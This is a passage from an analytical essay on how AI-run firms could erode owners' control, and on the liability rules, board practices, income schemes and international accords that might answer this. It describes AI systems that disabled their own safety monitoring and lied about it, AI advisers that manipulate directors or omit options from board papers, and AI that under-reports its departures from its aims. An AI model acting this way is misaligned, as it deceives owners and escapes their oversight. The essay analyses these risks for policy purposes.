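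Some researchers argue that owners will lose effective control even if nobody plans it, because companies that keep humans in charge will lose to those that don't. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the result in *What failure looks like* (2019) and discussed how it might come about in a 2023 interview on Patel's podcast, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. Its title refers to humans losing influence through many small steps, without a sudden takeover by AI.

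For companies, the argument has five premises:

1. AI comes to make better and faster business decisions than people.
2. People cannot closely check those decisions without losing much of the benefit.
3. Companies that insist on checking therefore fall behind, so they either give up control or lose their customers and investors.
4. Once companies depend on AI, no single company can afford to take control back.
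5. The AI pursues something other than what the owners want.

The first four premises are enough to move decisions from people to AI. The fifth is needed for the owners to lose by it.

The first premise is about the future, since AI has not yet made a profit from a shop or a café. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI remained worse than good managers at major decisions, competition would favour the companies that kept their managers.

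In support of the second premise, Kulveit and colleagues say that AI's work will be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee. Christiano adds that companies run by AI will deal mainly with other AI systems. For example, an AI might choose a marketing strategy because it works on the AI agents that do the customers' shopping. A human manager might be unable to judge the strategy except by whether it made money.

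Anthropic's engineers already direct agents that produce ten times as much text as the engineers could read in a working week. But a company could leave a million pricing decisions to an AI and have people review only the ten largest decisions of the year, which take months anyway. Competition should therefore shift control of routine decisions to AI first, and put the least pressure on companies to hand over decisions about mergers and strategy.

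Routine decisions can limit the choices left to the board. Suppose an AI signs hundreds of small contracts, each reasonable by itself, that move a company's suppliers and software to one country. By the time the directors discuss leaving that country, the company may be unable to afford it. The directors would still make the major decision, but the AI's earlier choices would have largely determined it.

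The third premise depends on how much oversight costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose that companies without oversight grow by 10% a year and companies with it grow by 7%. If the two groups start at the same size, the companies with oversight will still have 43% of the combined business after ten years and 37% after twenty. Owners would have time to react to such a slow decline.

Oversight also prevents mistakes. If 5% of the companies without oversight collapsed each year, that group would grow by only 4.5% a year on average (1.10 × 0.95), and the companies with oversight would grow faster. At a collapse rate of 2.7%, the two groups would grow equally fast. The premise is most likely to be true if AI rarely ruins a company, or if its mistakes mostly harm outsiders. It could also be true for a while if disasters are rare but large, because companies without oversight could do well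 for years before one happened.

Christiano gives two reasons people might not turn off AI systems that had started to cause harm. The systems might be able to prevent it, or turning them off might be too damaging because rivals would keep using theirs. He told Patel that he expects the second problem much sooner. His main example is an army that depends on robots and can't switch them off in the middle of a war. A company could switch its systems off more easily, since it can usually survive a bad quarter, and regulators could make all the companies in an industry do so together.

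The fifth premise comes mainly from Christiano's 2019 essay. Training by trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure, so AI may become much better at raising a company's reported profit than at doing what its owners really want. At first, raising profit also serves the owners' aims. Later, the easiest way to raise it may be to manipulate customers or win over regulators. Investors would still own shares in increasingly profitable companies and might try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

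The fifth premise seems to be the crux, because Christiano's hopeful scenario also puts AI in charge of companies. He told Patel that he typically imagines people putting their money in an index fund, which owns shares in many companies, while AI systems run those companies and compete with each other. He considers this one of the more desirable futures that seem achievable. The AI systems act on the owners' behalf in this scenario, but not in the 2019 essay. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, e is high and E is low in both, but α differs.

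Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose influence even if each AI system did what its designers intended. They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people still have considerable wealth, perhaps from shares or government payments, but they have less say in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Shareholders could be relatively disempowered for years without complaining, since their dividends would be rising.

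### Dismissal, monitoring and obedience

Owners might keep control because they could still dismiss the AI. In some ways this would be easier than dismissing a chief executive, because an AI receives no severance pay and has no personal ties to the board. The owners could also test a possible replacement on last year's decisions before switching.

But the power to dismiss is useful only to owners who know when to use it. The shareholders Berle and Means described could vote out the board too, but mostly didn't. Owners also need a suitable replacement. If every good model tended to inflate reported profits, replacing one with another would not help.

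AI could reduce both problems by making owners better informed. If an AI could investigate a planned purchase for $1,000 instead of $1 million, the shareholder with 0.1% of the company would have a reason to pay for the investigation whenever it had more than a 1% chance of preventing the $100 million loss. Cheap investigation could make small shareholders more active than they have been since Berle and Means wrote. For a board, raising E from 0.1 to 0.6 would reduce the share of decisions settled by the AI's proposals from 85.5% to 38%.

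This works only if the board can verify what the monitoring AI reports. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the superior can check immediately and without effort, from soft information, which the superior can only accept or ignore. A report that an invoice is $2 million higher than the contract allows is close to hard information, because a director can compare the two documents. A report that a strategy is sound is soft information. A board that relies on soft information gives the monitor some of its control. The monitor may also have the same blind spots as the first AI, as Seymour Cash did with Claudius. *What failure looks like* raises the related worry that once AI outthinks people, only other AI systems can police it, and those systems may fail in the same ways.

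Another objection is that obedient AI could strengthen legal control. Human managers protect their own careers and departments, and instructions change as they pass down a company. If each of five levels of management carried out 90% of what the level above intended, only 59% of the chief executive's intentions would be carried out at the bottom (0.9^5). An AI that followed instructions faithfully could carry out nearly all of those intentions, which would give owners more effective control than they have had over human managers.

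The possibility of obedient AI is a strong objection to the idea that AI must weaken human control, but it does not guarantee that the right people gain. An obedient AI strengthens whoever writes its instructions. If the chief executive writes them, shareholders could lose influence, because the executive would no longer need the cooperation of managers who might warn the board.

Employees would lose influence too. Today a company that wants to hide that it has polluted a river needs people to falsify the records, and any of them can refuse or tell a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and that this protection is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Christiano similarly told Patel that even a dictator needs the help of very many people, whereas with powerful AI one person could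 give the orders and machines would carry them out.

### Persuasive advisers

An AI adviser could also gain effective control by changing what directors want. *What failure looks like* gives persuasion as an example of a goal that is easy to measure. An adviser can learn by trial and error how to win someone's vote, but it can't learn that way whether the vote would serve the person's own aims.

A company could accidentally train an AI adviser to write convincing proposals instead of finding good projects. This might happen if the company trained the adviser on how often the board accepted its proposals. Training it on how the projects turned out would be better, but some results, such as those of a merger, can take years to appear.

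It is also hard to say when advice becomes manipulation. Christiano told Patel that persuasion is a messy case, between uses of AI that people want and uses that others might be uncomfortable with. A board could not simply forbid persuasion, because it wants its adviser to argue well for a good merger.

A rough calculation shows how much an AI's persuasion could matter in a boardroom. Suppose seven directors decide independently, each with a 40% chance of supporting a merger. The merger then has a 29% chance of getting a majority. If the AI's arguments raised each director's chance to 41%, the merger's chance would rise only to 31%, but if they raised it to 60%, the merger's chance would be 71%.

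Directors have some protection against a persuasive adviser. They discuss proposals with each other, know their own company well, and can ask another AI to argue the opposite case. But a director may have no opinion yet about a company the AI proposed buying last week, and new opinions are often easier to shape than old ones.

An adviser can also influence a decision without persuading anyone, by choosing what to leave out. Suppose an AI prepares the board's papers on an old factory and compares closing it with selling it, but leaves out refitting it. The directors could weigh both options carefully, reject the AI's recommendation and still never consider refitting the factory, even if that was the best choice.

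## What rules and institutions such a world would need

An AI that leaves the best option out of a board's papers breaks no law. If AI is to run firms and do most work while people stay in charge and have enough to live on, today's company law will not be enough, and neither will more chips, power stations and robots. Five other things would have to be in place:

1. AI systems that pursue the aims a firm gives them and report truthfully.
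2. A person or an insured organisation that answers for each decision AI makes.
3. Boards that can judge what an AI proposes, and can replace it.
4. An income for people whose wages fall.
5. Agreement between states, so that firms can't escape the rules by moving.

### Dependable systems

Owners who leave decisions to an AI control their firm only through the aims they set and the reports they read. Honest reports can matter more than strict obedience. Suppose one AI departs from its aims in 10 of every 1,000 decisions and reports 90% of those departures, so the owners never hear about one of them. A second AI departs from its aims half as often but reports only 10% of its departures, so the owners never hear about an average of 4.5 per 1,000 decisions.

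Current systems fall short on both counts. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring and that one had falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In November, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

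A firm can measure an AI's dependability itself if the AI makes decisions frequently. To be 95% confident that the AI fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure. An insurer with 250,000 claims a year handles that many in about six weeks, although people would need 2,500 hours to check them at five minutes each. A company that buys two rivals a year will never have enough cases to test an AI's decisions about acquisitions this way. Each update to the model also makes the old results less informative.

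The main objection to requiring reliable AI is that firms have never had reliable staff either. Employees steal, lie and misread instructions, and companies survive by dividing duties and auditing the accounts. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but copies of one model can all start making the same mistake at once, which human employees rarely do. Firms could reasonably let present systems make small, reversible decisions, but should expect much more reliability before letting one commit most of their money.

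### Someone to answer for each decision

Software has no money to pay damages and cannot go to prison, so anyone it harms needs a person or an organisation to hold responsible. The person responsible does not have to review every decision. For example, a head of purchasing already answers for contracts that other employees sign.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The University of San Diego (2025) argued in a letter supporting the bill that such a defence would leave injured people with no recourse. The change is modest, since even the bill's opponents agreed with the principle, according to the letter. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was more at fault, so a retailer and its AI supplier can still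 blame each other.

European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to put a new product liability directive into national law. Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if the company was not at fault, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The directive does not cover lost money, so a manufacturer whose agent overpaid for steel by $30 million could not use it to recover the loss.

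The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. A Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

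The AI Act requires records for only some uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, firms using "high-risk" AI must have competent people oversee it and must keep its logs for at least six months. The high-risk uses in the Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications and scoring borrowers, but not choosing a merger or closing a factory. The law firm Cooley notes that an amending law of July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for those in the act's main list.

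Six months is also a short time to keep logs of business decisions. If a company discovers in the third year of a five-year contract that its AI ignored a cheaper supplier, the logs from the week it signed may be gone. A sensible rule would require keeping them for as long as somebody could sue.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It wants to see a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems go next, and a record of what happened when the AI behaved abnormally. For the steel contract, the company's documentation might name the head of purchasing as the reviewer, cap the agent's authority at $5 million, and require a human decision whenever a price is more than 10% above the market. The agent agreed to pay 43% above the market, so the deal would have stopped for a human decision.

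Firms could also use a scheme written for AI developers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A retailer could assign these to a board committee, the head of the department that uses the AI, a risk team and the internal auditors.

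Having a named person to hold responsible does little for a victim if nobody can pay, and US insurers are making it easier to exclude AI from their policies. Carrier Management (2026) reports growing interest in standard clauses that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and officers. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Insurers may not use every exclusion that regulators approve, though, and some may charge extra for the risk instead.

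Insurers have good reason to worry about AI-run firms that share a model, because one fault could affect them all in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a year. It expects ten claims, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never see more than 20, so $200 million is enough for nearly any year. If all the firms rent the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that affects every copy, the average cost is the same, but a year with the fault costs $10 billion. A government that wanted every AI-run firm to carry insurance might have to cover the largest losses itself.

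Critics could object that the named person will be just a scapegoat. The AI Act partly meets this objection for high-risk uses by requiring overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For other uses, a court could ask whether the person had the power to stop the AI and enough time to notice that they should.

### Boards that can judge and replace the AI

Directors stay in charge only if they can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and AI could help them do it. Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that AI narrows the gap between what executives know and what directors know. Courts and investors may then expect directors to find risks that the available tools would have shown them. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells such tools, but the legal point is plausible because whether directors count as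 properly informed depends partly on what information is easy to get.

A July 2026 Deloitte study cited by Jørgensen found that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised the use of AI in board work, and that most had no AI policy for their boards.

A board would need advice from a second model, made by a different developer, to judge an AI that runs the company. The second model would need its own access to contracts, accounts and complaints, because it could not detect what a summary omits if both models read the same one.

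The board would also have to reserve some decisions for people. Company law already keeps mergers and a few other matters with the directors. An AI-run firm should probably also reserve changes to the AI's goals and spending limits, and the choice of the system that monitors it. The board would need limits on totals too, because a rule that people must approve any contract above $10 million would miss 300 contracts of $1 million that together tie the company to one country. To catch these, the board could require people to approve any step that takes one country's share of purchases above 30%.

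Finally, the board has to be able to dismiss the AI. A firm could give a second supplier's model a twentieth of the work all year, which would keep that model connected to the firm's systems and provide results to compare. This would cost money, and the firm would lose some of the benefit of having one system with access to everything, but it would make the threat of dismissal believable.

All of this takes time, and competitors can gain by skipping it. Suppose a good decision earns $10 million, a bad one loses $20 million, and the AI makes a bad one 10% of the time. A two-week review catches half of the bad decisions, but delaying a good decision costs $500,000. On average, the review saves $1 million per decision (0.1 × 0.5 × $20 million) and costs $450,000 (0.9 × $500,000), so it is worth doing.

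However, a rival that makes four such decisions a year without review has a 66% chance (0.9^4) of making no bad ones, in which case it finishes the year $2 million ahead of a firm that reviewed the same four. Investors who compare the two after one year will usually prefer the careless firm, even though the careful one does better on average.

If the delay cost $5 million instead, as it might when a competitor has just cut its prices, the review would cost $4.5 million to save $1 million. Firms should therefore leave fast decisions to the AI and review the slow, expensive ones. A regulator could protect careful firms by requiring every company in an industry to review the same kinds of decision. Those kinds would be hard to define, because a company in a hurry can divide one large decision into many small ones.

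### Income for people whose wages fall

Most working-age adults live on wages. If AI does their work for less, the money they used to earn goes to customers through lower prices and to the owners of companies, chips and land. In Karger and colleagues' scenario of rapid AI progress, the median economist expected the richest 10% of Americans to hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, a share they last held in 1939.

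Existing unemployment benefits are designed for people who will soon find another job. The simplest alternative is a basic income, the same payment to every adult whether or not they work. Paying $12,000 a year to each of the about 276 million US adults implied by Karger and colleagues' figures would cost $3.3 trillion a year. The table compares this with the cost of paying only people who have lost their jobs. It uses the economists' estimate that AI would remove 10 million people from the labour force by 2050, and a much larger number for an economy in which AI does most work. The calculations use today's number of adults throughout.

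| Scheme | Yearly cost | Share of US output in 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 to each of 276 million adults | $3.3 trillion | 5% |
| $50,000 to each of 10 million displaced workers | $0.5 trillion | 1% |
| $50,000 to each of 100 million displaced workers | $5 trillion | 7% |

The economists' forecasts imply that output in 2050 would be about $70 trillion in today's prices with rapid progress, compared with about $56 trillion in their overall forecast. (The published figures, $54.7 trillion and $43.7 trillion, appear to be in 2017 prices.) The basic income would take just under a quarter of the $14 trillion difference. Today it would take roughly 11% of output, which would be much harder to afford. Payments to displaced workers are cheaper while few workers are displaced, but officials would have to decide whether each worker lost their job to AI or for another reason.

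The money can't come mainly from wage taxes if wages are falling. One proposal in the survey assumed that a value-added tax of 0.7% would raise $120 billion a year. At that rate, a $3.3 trillion scheme would need a tax of about 19%. Someone who spent less than about $62,000 a year would still get more from the scheme than they paid in this tax.

A tax on computing power would raise much less. The world spends almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, so even a 20% tax on all of that spending would bring in $200 billion, or 6% of the cost of the US scheme alone.

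Governments could instead give people shares in companies, or hold the shares for them in a public fund. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need $83 trillion to pay every adult $12,000 a year, which is nearly a fifth more than the economy's entire forecast output for 2050. A government would have to start building it long before wages fell. The advantage of shares over benefits is that a future government would usually find it harder to take away people's property than to cut a benefit in its next budget. That could matter a great deal if voters had lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed at work.

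Economists were divided on basic income, with 37.4% in favour and 38.2% against, while 47.9% of the public supported it. The economists expected a basic income to lower labour force participation by two percentage points, or about 5.5 million people. A tax on computing power was less popular, with 45.9% against. Only 13.7% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public.

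The economists' favourite policy was retraining, which 71.8% supported, although they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. If progress was rapid, they expected it to bring 2.76 million people into the labour force by 2030, little more than a quarter of the 10 million they expected AI to remove by 2050. Retraining also works only while there are jobs that people do better than machines or that customers want a person to do. The economists mostly expected such jobs to remain plentiful. If AI did most work, the case for retraining would be weaker, and whether a basic income discourages people from working would matter much less.

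### Coordination between states

A country that taxes AI-run firms heavily, or makes them wait for human review, may lose them to a country that does neither. A company with $1 billion in annual profits saves $150 million a year by moving from a 30% tax to a 15% one. States can reduce this problem by regulating what firms sell within their borders. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers companies from outside the EU that place AI on its market. But a state will find it harder to tax profits that a company books elsewhere, or to regulate how a foreign board makes decisions.

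The UK has made the most ambitious recent proposal. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which the UK would try to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
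- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Until then, the guardrails are too general for a government to know what it would have to do. An agreement would also need to include the countries with the leading developers, which have the most to lose from restrictions.

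The United States has an agreement with companies rather than with other governments. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives their reports.

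According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in December that each would form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

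Neither initiative deals with ordinary firms run by AI. Suppose a supermarket chain rents a model from one of the six companies and lets it set prices, choose suppliers and decide which shops to close. The developer's auditor would check controls against dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House also wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Nobody would have to check whether the model's reports to the chain's directors about profits are true, who is responsible for closing a shop, or whether the chain could change suppliers. The compact's first guardrail could in principle apply to the supermarket, but the next two are about developers. Neither initiative provides an income for the chain's former workers.

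Regulating developers first is defensible, because when one developer fixes a fault in its model, the fix reaches thousands of firms at once. But it does nothing about a company that gives a sound model a harmful aim, such as raising this year's profit by any legal means.

The UK intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, even though Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense for the most powerful models, because developers could train them in another country, but it makes less sense for the supermarket, whose shops can't move abroad. Without waiting for a treaty, a state could require large firms to keep the records and to name the person who answers for each kind of decision their AI makes.
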